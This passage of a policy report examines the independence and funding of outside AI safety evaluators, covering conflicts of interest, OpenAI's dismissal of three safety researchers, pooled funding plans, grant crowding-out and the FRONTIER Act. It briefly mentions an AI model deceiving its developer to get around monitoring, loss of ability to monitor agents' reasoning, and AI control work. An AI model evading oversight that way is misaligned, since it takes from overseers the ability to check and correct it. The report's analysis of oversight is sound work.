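The outside evaluator catches 14 of the 20 faults the company missed if her errors are unrelated to the company's, but only 4 if they are similar. She finds 70 of the 100 faults in both cases, so a funder who looked only at her overall record couldn't tell the difference. A less skilled evaluator who missed half of all faults, but whose errors were unrelated to the company's, would catch 10 of the 20 and be more useful than the skilled one with similar errors. Nobody can measure the real figures directly, because faults that everyone missed aren't counted.

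The arithmetic also assumes that evaluators report everything they find. If the evaluator catches those 14 faults but leaves half of them out of her report to stay on good terms with the company, the company may fix all 14, but customers and regulators learn about only 7. Evaluators are most likely to leave faults out because they depend on the company for money and access. Shared training, tools and friends are more likely to make them miss the same faults as the company. A donor who replaces the company's fees can therefore still be paying for a team that misses those faults.

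### Fees and free computing power

METR refuses money from AI companies and their employees, and CNBC reported in October that it took no payment from OpenAI for its assessment of the Hugging Face attack. But METR says in a disclosure quoted by NPR that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to have "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

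Transluce has a similar arrangement for its assessment of OpenAI's alignment tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment, but that OpenAI will pay for computing and provide devices and a workspace. That seems a fairly minor tie, because Transluce needs those things only for the pilot. METR also uses free access for its other research, so a quarrel with one company could disrupt much more of its work.

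In September, Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside Anthropic to test its safeguards and judge whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic is paying for this work directly. NPR points out that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, and that the two firms' press releases didn't address the conflict. A harsh report from Faculty could make it harder for Accenture to sell those tools.

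Financial auditing shows how this kind of double role can go wrong. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) describe how Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited. Andersen ignored signs of fraud, and Enron later collapsed. Koivula and Tlaie add that, according to empirical research on financial auditing, such incentives systematically bias auditors' findings in management's favour.

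They don't quantify the bias, and Enron is a notorious failure that anyone making this argument would choose. So the evidence from auditing is a good reason to expect some bias, but a poor guide to how much. The bias could well be worse in AI. A listed company must be audited, so its managers can at most look for a friendlier auditor, whereas an AI company can usually do without an evaluator. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

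Some auditors have tried to rule out such conflicts. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) describes the founding of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, which wanted auditors to answer only to the public or a regulator and to have no financial ties to the companies they examine. Auditors would find this rule hard to follow, because some of the association's founders ran auditing firms and New York City had already passed a law that made companies commission audits themselves.

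### Control over access and publication

An evaluator who refuses fees still needs the company's permission to see anything that isn't public. OpenAI isn't paying Transluce under their agreement, yet each member of Transluce's embedded team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks on site, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information.

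Each of these powers has a reasonable purpose. A company shouldn't have to give a stranger its unreleased models without a security check. But because OpenAI approves the evaluator's staff, it could also keep out a persistent critic, and an evaluator who expects that might not propose one.

Transluce has negotiated some protection. It will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI granted or refused, and it can say publicly if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there too. The committee will see results that Transluce can't publish, including those about models used only inside OpenAI. But if its members ignore a serious problem, outsiders may never hear about it.

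The timing puts a subtler pressure on Transluce. Its pilot with OpenAI begins in early December, and the two intend to follow it with a larger assessment, with broader access, in early 2027. They haven't settled the details, so Transluce will probably be negotiating the terms of the larger assessment while it finishes its report on the pilot. It has a lot to gain from a good relationship with OpenAI at that point.

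Publishing a list of the requests a company refused helps only with records that an evaluator knows to ask for. Employees can tell her what she has overlooked, which is why OpenAI's treatment of the staff who talked to evaluators has attracted so much attention.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. The Wall Street Journal seems to have broken the story. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the Journal's report that, according to people familiar with the matter, the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Most later articles draw on the Journal, on posts the three wrote on X on 8 October, or on OpenAI's reply there the next day. NPR reported both sides in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's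 commitment to safety* (2026), which appears on the website of its member station KJZZ.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood Research investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. He thinks OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

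Balesni, who was also involved in investigating the attack, said OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to third-party safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI fired her for getting into an executive's email. She said she had needed the access for earlier work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

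OpenAI disputes all of this. In a statement printed at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It also referred to a breach of trust beyond what they had described, and said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The company told NPR that each of the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

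OpenAI has released too little detail for anyone outside the company to tell who is right. An employee whose job is to talk to METR could still give it something he had no right to share. People who already distrust OpenAI will believe the researchers, but the company might have good legal reasons for saying so little.

The dismissals could weaken outside evaluation whichever account is true. Investigators rely on staff to explain records and point out what is missing, and an employee who doesn't know where the limits are will probably say less than she is allowed to. The three wrote to OpenAI's leadership asking it to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

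The rules that followed in November are clearer but restrictive. In Apollo Research's assessment, for example, an employee who isn't on the approved list may approach the assessors, but OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation, according to an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio. An employee therefore couldn't use this channel to report a worrying discovery without OpenAI finding out. OpenAI did choose METR as one of the four November assessors, although Balesni and Korbak had also feared that it would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR.

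### Shares, job moves and friendships

Evaluators can also have a financial interest in a company that isn't their client. Koivula and Tlaie warn that some people qualified to assess AI models used to work for the companies that make them, and may still own shares they can't yet sell. An assessor with a large holding would lose money if her report delayed a profitable product. Others may hope to work for the company later, as some regulators do for firms they used to oversee.

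Little public evidence shows how common these ties are among AI evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols for the November assessments. A cool-off period is usually a wait before someone can move between an assessor and the company it assessed. Such a rule would make assessors less tempted to please a future employer, but fewer experts would be willing to do the work.

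A company may want to buy an evaluator. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values staying separate. Still, an evaluator's investors would have a reason to avoid offending a company that might make such an offer.

Social ties are better documented because METR has disclosed its own. It works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies. In the report on one of its evaluations, METR disclosed that some of the people directly involved had close personal relationships with company employees. It has also adopted a conflict-of-interest policy meant to balance the skills a project needs against possible bias.

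Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. He is surely right for now, because the field is so small. A rule against hiring anyone with friends at OpenAI or Anthropic would exclude many of the people who know how frontier models work.

Evaluators could be more lenient toward friends at the companies they assess, but sharing those friends' outlook may be the bigger problem. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports for Axios that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism. Many safety researchers inside the companies belong to the same circles. If both groups think mainly about AI escaping human control, both may neglect other risks, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, even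 if the evaluators aren't trying to please the companies.

Shared software can have the same effect. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on an OpenAI model to read most of the evidence, and Ryan Greenblatt later wrote that its output was often "missing key details", according to Mother Jones. If OpenAI's staff use the same model to search the same records, the two teams could easily overlook the same transcripts. An evaluator can reduce this risk by using another company's model for part of the analysis and having people read a random sample.

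Hiring from other professions would also help evaluators stay independent. At the 2024 workshop on protecting outside testers, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence called for a larger pool of trained evaluators and for lawyers and auditors to work alongside AI specialists (Freedom to Tinker, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)*, 2024). Lawyers and auditors may know less about language models, but they are less likely to have learned how to test them from the people who built them.

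### Four ways to pay

Evaluators could be funded in several ways, each with a different weakness. Companies could pay them directly, as Anthropic pays Accenture. Donors could pay, as they do for much of METR's work. Companies could instead pay into a common fund and let a neutral body choose the evaluators, or taxpayers could bear the cost.

| Who pays | Independence from the company | Scale | Speed |
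|---|---|---|---|
| The company being assessed | Weak, because the company can choose someone else next time | Grows with demand | A contract is enough to start |
| Philanthropists | No fees to lose, though the company still controls access | Depends on a few donors' priorities | Quick once a donor is convinced |
| A pooled levy on companies | No direct fees, but companies could withhold money or access | Grows with the companies' spending | Slow, because rivals must agree on rules or a government must impose them |
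| Public budgets | Strong on money, though officials may have political reasons to go easy | Depends on each budget | Slow to start, quicker once an institute exists |

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, who wants governments to license evaluators, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on big AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff" unless a government oversees them. Evaluators paid by these companies risk losing clients if they are strict, and licensing would mean they also risked losing their licence if they were lenient. Whether licensing worked would depend on how often the government checked evaluators, and on conflict-of-interest rules such as those in the bills now before legislators.

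Philanthropy avoids that problem and has paid for much of the existing independent evaluation. Koivula and Tlaie consider it unpredictable and too small to support a large sector. Large pledges to METR since then weaken their claim that it is too small, but not their claim that it is unpredictable. A few donors with similar views can also recreate the shared outlook that leads to similar errors.

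Public funding is the surest protection against pressure from companies, because the evaluator's salary doesn't depend on them, but it exposes the evaluator to pressure from politicians. A government that wants its AI industry to grow quickly may not welcome a report that would delay an important model. The American institute's recent silence about its research shows how easily a public evaluator can stop informing the public.

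### A common fund for assessments

Koivula and Tlaie's plan, published in July 2025, remains one of the more developed versions of a pooled levy. They take their model from German industry. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, killing one person and injuring several others, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the inspection organisations that now check products ranging from cars to medical devices.

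Their equivalent for AI is an "AI Assessment Fund". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would convene the founding members and provide the first money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. Each company might then contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion at the time, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie say this is similar to the average audit fee of a large American listed company. Philanthropists could also contribute.

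The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so a company couldn't hire an evaluator known for lenient reports or refuse to pay one that had embarrassed it. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set conditions for assessors, such as experience in attacking models to find their weaknesses and good security of their own, and would approve evaluation methods and update them as the technology changed.

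Koivula and Tlaie recognise that separating the payer from the assessor isn't enough. They want assessors to move on from a company after a set period, as the auditors of listed companies in Britain must. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. In the longer run, Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will charge less to companies that pass a credible assessment. Insurers would help because they lose money if a lenient assessor misses something. Koivula and Tlaie admit that insurance is hard to arrange for harms that could spread around the world, and that it would need clear laws on who is liable.

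The fund would make evaluators clearly more independent financially than client fees do, and about as independent as philanthropy does. It would do less to secure their access to models. A company could contribute its share and then give the fund's assessor only four days with a model, or a version from which the assessor could learn very little. To prevent this, the fund would need the power to set minimum terms of access, and it isn't obvious why companies would voluntarily grant it that power.

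The boiler association had more than 20 founders, so no single member could easily have dominated it. An AI assessment fund would get most of its money from a handful of companies. If contributions were voluntary, the fund might have to cut staff if one large company withdrew, and its managers would know that when they chose an assessor for that company. If the Frontier Model Forum set up the fund, the companies under assessment would also have a say in its original rules. A compulsory levy would solve the first problem, and a founding board with no industry majority would help with the second.

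The fund would probably be large enough. Four companies each paying $10 million to $50 million a year would raise $40 million to $200 million, compared with the British institute's ordinary annual budget of £66 million. But the formula could lead to disputes. A company that builds data centres for many purposes could claim that little of the cost relates to general-purpose AI, and one that rents its computing power might report little capital spending. It would be simpler to charge for the computing used to train and run models, whoever owns the chips.

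Rotation is harder to judge. It would stop an assessor from growing too comfortable with one company, but the Hugging Face investigators substantially revised their report after repeated visits. With so few qualified organisations, strict rotation could mean losing a team that has spent two years learning how a company trains its models, then waiting months for its replacement to catch up. Having the new assessor work beside the old one for a while would cost more but keep some of that knowledge.

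The plan's main weakness has been how long it is taking to set up. More than a year after Koivula and Tlaie proposed it, Anthropic wrote that there was still "no settled system for funding independent evaluation", and that it would prefer pooled or government money in the long term. Philanthropists can fund an independent team sooner than the companies or a government can create such a system, and a company can hire a consultancy sooner still.

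### Co-operation as the price of access

Evaluators tend to defend their compromises on the grounds that they need a company's co-operation to study models other outsiders cannot see. They therefore accept limits and tell readers about them. METR's disclosures fit this approach, as does Transluce's statement that its access to OpenAI is "not comparable" to an employee's. AEF-1, the voluntary standard that sets a minimum of 20 business days of testing in many cases, also calls for evaluators to disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest.

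Disclosure lets readers decide how far to trust a report, but it doesn't make the report more complete. A customer who learns that an evaluator had too little time still doesn't know what it would have found with more. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that evaluators have so little bargaining power that they can only decide which terms their dignity will let them accept. They would have more if they all refused to work below agreed minimum terms. This could fail, because a company with no legal duty to admit evaluators could release its model without them.

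The record so far partly supports the evaluators who chose to co-operate. METR and Redwood Research published a very embarrassing account of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI still invited METR back. But OpenAI was then facing intense public criticism, and ITPro notes that the company presented the November assessments partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord on AI. Excluding its best-known evaluator would have looked very bad. OpenAI may be less accommodating when an evaluator finds something damaging that the public doesn't already know.

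## What an extra grant adds, and what that means for philanthropic funders

Donors can fund evaluators so that they don't depend on companies' fees, but companies would still control what evaluators can access. Whether this is the best use of a donor's next $10 million depends on what companies and other donors would do without it.

The best use of an extra grant can differ from the best overall split of funding. Suppose the ideal way to spend $100 million on safety is $60 million inside companies and $40 million outside them. If companies will spend $70 million anyway and outside groups have only $10 million, a donor with $20 million should give all of it to the outside groups, even though company work deserves the larger share of the total.

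A funder can allow for crowding out with a simple formula:

net addition = grant × (1 − c)

Here c is the share of the work that companies would have paid for anyway. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a fellowship that trains researchers for companies' safety teams. If companies would have paid for 70% of that training, c is 0.7 and the grant adds $3 million of work. If the donor instead funds research into emotional dependence on chatbots, and companies would have paid for 10% of it, c is 0.1 and the grant adds $9 million of work. The training would have to do three times as much good per dollar of added work to match the research.

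The value of c depends more on the piece of work than on who does it. It is high if a non-profit runs a pre-release test that a company was about to commission, but close to zero if the same non-profit studies something the company would rather not know.

Mistakes about c matter most when c is high. A donor who thinks c is 0.8 when it is really 0.9 gets $1 million of extra work from a $10 million grant, half the $2 million they expected. If they think c is 0.1 when it is really 0.2, they still get $8 million of extra work instead of $9 million.

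The formula also assumes that a company spends none of the money it saves on other safety work. A company could put the savings into another safety project, but The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that safety research at Anthropic competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, so some of the savings could easily go towards a more capable model.

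### How much companies would pay anyway

Funders have to guess c, because companies disclose little about their safety spending. Anthropic's draft prospectus for its stock market listing didn't give a figure. But Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company said about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in one sample week in July 2026.

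Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, Anthropic spent about $356 million on computing for safety in those six months, excluding salaries. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the 6% comes from a single week that may not be typical and the $5.93 billion covers more than research. The 6% may also be too low, since Anthropic counted computing as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally.

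Even so, Anthropic probably spends far more on computing for safety than most donors could offer. It also has $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If it does too little safety work, that is probably because its leaders want the chips and people for something else, and a grant wouldn't change that.

Companies have less reason to pay for some other kinds of research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that frontier companies are well placed to do work that needs their models and a lot of computing power, but that "in many kinds of useful inquiry, labs do not retain a comparative advantage". OpenAI wants outsiders to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any one company's plans. Donors are therefore less likely to replace OpenAI's own spending if they fund alignment theory than if they fund large experiments on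 language models.

### When outside work changes what companies do

If outside work pushes companies to do more themselves, c is negative. With c at −0.2, for example, a $10 million grant leads to $12 million of work.

A dispute over one of Anthropic's risk reports may be an example. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research. Part of the evidence was a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, and METR objected to its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR then updated its review to allow for changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR's pressure seems to have worked, although Anthropic may have planned some of the changes anyway, and a better report doesn't necessarily mean a safer model. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent is clearer evidence, because it exposed flaws that OpenAI hadn't known about and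 could then fix.

Public comparisons might also make companies compete on safety. In May 2026 a Coefficient Giving grantmaker listed a credible scorecard of AI companies among dozens of projects that somebody needed to start. A scorecard could be cheap relative to its effect, but companies might improve only what it measured. But outside testing can lead a company to cut its own tests, if it expects METR or a state institute to catch any problems.

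Work that nobody uses adds little, however small c is. If only a third of the $9 million of chatbot research proved useful, it would be worth $3 million, as much as the fellowship would be if all its graduates did useful work. Governments, customers and other researchers can use safety research too, so a donor shouldn't count only what companies adopt.

Companies adopt some outside work, such as Redwood Research's methods for AI control. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, an appeal to donors, says that companies have taken up methods first explored in small non-profits and universities. It doesn't estimate how many such methods companies ignored. Tests are probably easier to adopt than most research, because a company can run one on its next model without changing its training process.

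### Money or people

Philanthropic money for AI safety is growing fast. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says the funder committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million it committed in August.

That is roughly a sixfold increase in two years, and the number of experienced researchers has probably not kept up. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Its call for people to found new safety organisations, *Project Tailwind*, also describes talent as the bottleneck and offers a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder.

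Funders are short of staff too. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the May recruitment post that proposed the scorecard, a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. Without that person, the money would usually stay in an account for another year.

One reader of the post wasn't convinced, and named five organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that groups can have funding gaps because they are waiting for a review, could spend more only on less valuable work, or want to rely on more than one funder. So a good organisation can be short of money even when the largest funder has plenty.

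The shortage of people also depends on whom funders are willing to hire. The post's author had extended the deadline because too few people had applied, yet readers complained that the field keeps asking for talent and then rejecting capable applicants. Coefficient Giving does hire some new graduates, but a reader pointed out that all the graduates it gave as examples had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

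When researchers are scarce, a grant can crowd out other safety work, just as a company's spending can. A $10 million grant would pay for about 28 technical employees for a year, based on the Institute for Progress's estimate of CAISI's staff costs. If 20 of them left other safety jobs that nobody else could fill, the grant would add the work of only eight.

### Pay and moves between sectors

Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it supports to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete for staff. Higher salaries add to the number of safety researchers if they attract an engineer from an ordinary technology company, but if they attract someone from another evaluator, donors may just be paying more for the same work. Pay is an even bigger obstacle to hiring at universities.

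Senior people do leave the companies. The UK AI Security Institute says its technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Coefficient Giving thinks many people now at frontier companies could do more good by starting their own projects. When a safety researcher leaves, the company loses their work, but it can probably replace them more easily than an evaluator could, because its safety teams turn away so many applicants.

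More Anthropic employees may soon be able to afford to leave. The company listed its shares in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, but many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. After that, some could take a much lower salary with little effect on how they live. A donor who wants to recruit them should have the new jobs ready by then.

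AI systems could reduce the need for researchers. In an Anthropic experiment in April 2026, nine agents working in parallel recovered 97% of the performance gap on a safety research task, using about $18,000 of computing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. At about $18,000 each, $10 million would pay for the computing for more than 500 such projects. But people would still have to choose worthwhile problems and check the answers, so funders could find that good judgement was scarcer than researchers or money.

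### What different grants add

Fellowships that train people for companies have the highest risk of crowding out, because companies gain trained staff without paying for the training. A fellowship adds more if its graduates go to evaluators, governments or funders, which find it harder to fill posts. MATS has a stream that trains junior grantmakers for Coefficient Giving's technical safety team, which made more than $150 million of grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. If the shortage of grantmakers is as bad as Coefficient Giving thinks, that team may be one of the most useful places to send a fellow.

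Core funding lets an evaluator choose its own targets, while a project grant usually ties it to a task agreed in advance. Core funding adds the most when the evaluator uses it for work that companies wouldn't commission, and for training people from outside the field. Coefficient Giving plans to give Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years. That should pay for some work that no company would do, such as helping to investigate OpenAI's agents. But companies now work on AI control too, so c is probably higher for Redwood's research on it than when Redwood began.

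Companies have little reason to fund a university post whose holder may criticise them, so c should be low. As with doctoral training, the uncertainty is whether AI progress leaves enough time. Some academic projects can start faster. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, 12 days after its first conversation with him. The institute will encourage leading mathematicians to work on safety. This draws on people from outside the field, though it isn't clear how many of their results anyone will be able to apply.

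The same is true on a larger scale of Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving has approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, for Resolution's rigorous alignment research. If OpenAI is right that companies have no special advantage in theoretical research, most of this money should pay for work that would not otherwise be done, though a new organisation needs time to hire.

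Computing credits help researchers who have good questions but too few chips. Frontier companies already give some researchers free use of their models, so donors should check whether they would be paying for access that a company would have given away. Paying can still be worthwhile if it frees an evaluator from depending on the company's favour. Renting chips to study open-weight models avoids this problem.

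Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, typically $30,000 to $100,000, along with computing and office space in San Francisco or Berlin. In its latest call, which closed on 31 October, the institute preferred projects that use AI as the main tool over projects with large team budgets. That makes sense if researchers are scarce and AI can do much of the work. The call also covered neuroscience and nanotechnology, so not all of the money will go to safety.

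Some grants aim to change what governments do. Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, for work on how countries such as Britain, Japan and Canada can make AI safer. These countries could, for example, evaluate models and check that other countries keep to agreements. Companies are unlikely to pay for research on how governments can gain leverage over them, so c should be very low. But a low c won't help if no government acts on the research.

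### Grants that companies pay for

Companies also fund outside research, and their choices help show what they might pay for without donors. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a fund of just over $10 million, set up in October 2023 with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The Meridian Institute ran the fund until it announced its closure in 2025, and the companies' own forum has managed it directly since then.

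According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the fund has helped pay for SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which checks whether AI models could help someone do dangerous work with viruses. The test is useful, but companies already watch its subject closely. The four companies could easily have paid for everything without philanthropists' contributions. Before joining such a fund, a donor should ask whether the gift will lead the companies to add more money.

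The Alignment Project gives companies less control. The UK AI Security Institute created this project, which has over £27 million, and lists Anthropic, Microsoft, the Canadian and Australian governments' AI institutes and several philanthropic funders among the fund's other backers. In February 2026 (Business Today, 2026), OpenAI promised the fund $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. OpenAI says it has no influence over which projects the institute selects, and that its money will pay for more of the proposals experts have already reviewed.

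According to DIGIT, Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the company's support for the project "complements our internal alignment work". If so, the project is mostly paying for research that OpenAI wouldn't have done itself, though OpenAI might give less in future if other donors filled the fund. DIGIT also called £27 million a rounding error compared with the money going into AI development. That is a fair criticism of the companies' generosity, but individual grants of £50,000 to £1 million can still support a university team.

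Both funds could also save donors time. The AI Safety Fund chose its latest grantees from more than 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A donor without expert staff could ask either fund for good proposals that it couldn't afford. This would help if grantmakers are scarcer than money, because experts would already have reviewed the proposals.

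### Dependence on one funder

Coefficient Giving supplies most of the philanthropic money for AI safety. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million in 2025, a little over 70% of the money listed for all funders, and will give $1 billion in 2026, about 56% of the listed total. Many of these figures are guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gave it to another.

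A dominant funder can damage good projects by changing its mind. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it was closing its Forecasting Fund and told applicants to a call for AI forecasting projects that it would probably support fewer than planned, according to its *Request for Proposals*. The decision may have been sensible, but groups that depend on one funder can do little about such a change.

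Charities learned a harsher version of this lesson in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency company FTX collapsed. Non-profits lost grants that its Future Fund had promised, and some had to return money they had already received. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that organisations hoping for Anthropic money still remember that experience.

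The crowding-out formula applies to other donors as well as companies. If Coefficient Giving would have filled an evaluator's budget gap, a smaller donor who fills it first adds little to that evaluator's work, though Coefficient Giving can then spend its money elsewhere. But a second source of income makes the evaluator less vulnerable, which is probably why the grantmaker who replied to the critic of the recruitment post said that money from other funders was scarcer than Coefficient Giving's.

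More donors won't necessarily bring more variety in what gets funded. Coefficient Giving also advises dozens of other AI safety funders. Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, provide most of its money. She told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that she had always meant Coefficient Giving's research to be used by other donors too. Sharing research saves work, but if twenty donors take the same advice, they may all reject the same good idea.

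### Money that depends on AI companies

Much of the expected new money comes from the AI companies. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but the pledges aren't binding, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The company has also put nearly 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund that it owns. According to Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, the fund is for causes other than safety research, which Anthropic will continue to do inside the company. Safety groups therefore shouldn't count on receiving a large share of the fund.

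The same problem affects the funders that are reducing Coefficient Giving's share. The bulletin forecasts that the OpenAI Foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025. The foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI and can appoint its board, so this new source of money is not independent of the industry.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' value. A fall in AI share prices could leave evaluators short of money when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners. Donors who own AI shares might also hesitate to fund a report that could reduce their own wealth.

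Even donors who try to avoid this conflict can't fully remove it. Tuna and Moskovitz, who already planned to give away most of their wealth, moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes India's *Change agents* put the stake at about $500 million that November. They won't profit personally, but if Anthropic does well, they will have more to give away.

The appeal for independent funding gives several reasons to want donors with no stake in the industry. Companies may prefer safety work that helps their finances, outside researchers may find it easier to criticise them, and small groups can try methods that companies overlook. The argument about criticism is the strongest. The appeal's examples of neglected methods are less convincing, since interpretability and robustness together made up over a third of the companies' safety papers in the 2024 count. However,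 few of those papers may have used the kind of small models the appeal was referring to.

Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led work on that policy, has written that Anthropic's employees could be a major source of donations to the non-profits that might do the reviewing. METR already refuses such donations. Donors could solve part of the problem if those with Anthropic or OpenAI shares paid for theory, university posts and other work that doesn't judge either company, and left evaluators to donors without such shares. Donors without shares could also consider funding critics of the companies, such as PauseAI, who are unlikely to get much of Anthropic's money, according to Transformer.

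### Priorities for the next grant

These priorities put the safest choices for a donor with no ties to AI companies first.

1. Give evaluators core funding for several years, and encourage them to hire from other professions. This assumes that companies won't pay for findings they dislike, and that evaluators can get enough access to produce them.
2. Train grantmakers, research leaders and founders, including people leaving AI companies. This assumes that experienced people are scarcer than money.
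3. Pay for computing for researchers who already have good questions about open-weight models. This assumes that the findings will apply to frontier models and that people can check work done by AI agents.
4. Fund university posts and theoretical research. This assumes that very capable AI is far enough away for the results to matter.
5. Leave routine pre-release tests and training for company jobs to the companies. This assumes that they would pay for most of it themselves. If a company refuses to pay for an important test, a donor should reconsider.

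## What each mix implies for public spending and law

A donor can pay METR's staff but can't make OpenAI give them access. A government can require companies to open their records to an assessor and fine those that refuse. Governments have several other powers that donors lack, and which of these powers matter most depends on who does the safety work.

### What only governments can do

A government can license evaluators and revoke the licence of any that does poor work. Without licensing, customers have to judge for themselves whether an evaluator was strict enough, usually without seeing its evidence.

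Legal protection for employees who report a danger also has to come from government. A company can promise not to punish them, but it can change its policy later, and an employee who thinks the company broke its promise may have no good way to enforce it.

Government staff can handle classified information, which some tests for biological weapons require. Governments can also fund research for decades even if nobody can sell it, such as mathematical work on safety guarantees.

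If companies did most safety work, governments would mainly need to learn what the companies were finding and hold them responsible for harm. If evaluators did most of the checking, governments would need to guarantee them access and check the evaluators' own work. If universities did more of the work, their researchers would need grants, computing power and legal protection.

### If companies do most of the work

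The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, contains the most detailed American proposal for disclosure. It would apply to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations (a hundred trillion trillion). When releasing a new model, these companies would have to publish its intended uses, the results of its tests for catastrophic risk and how much outsiders took part in those tests. The larger companies would also have to tell the government, normally every three months, about catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

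The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Companies would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident". Such incidents include the theft of model weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

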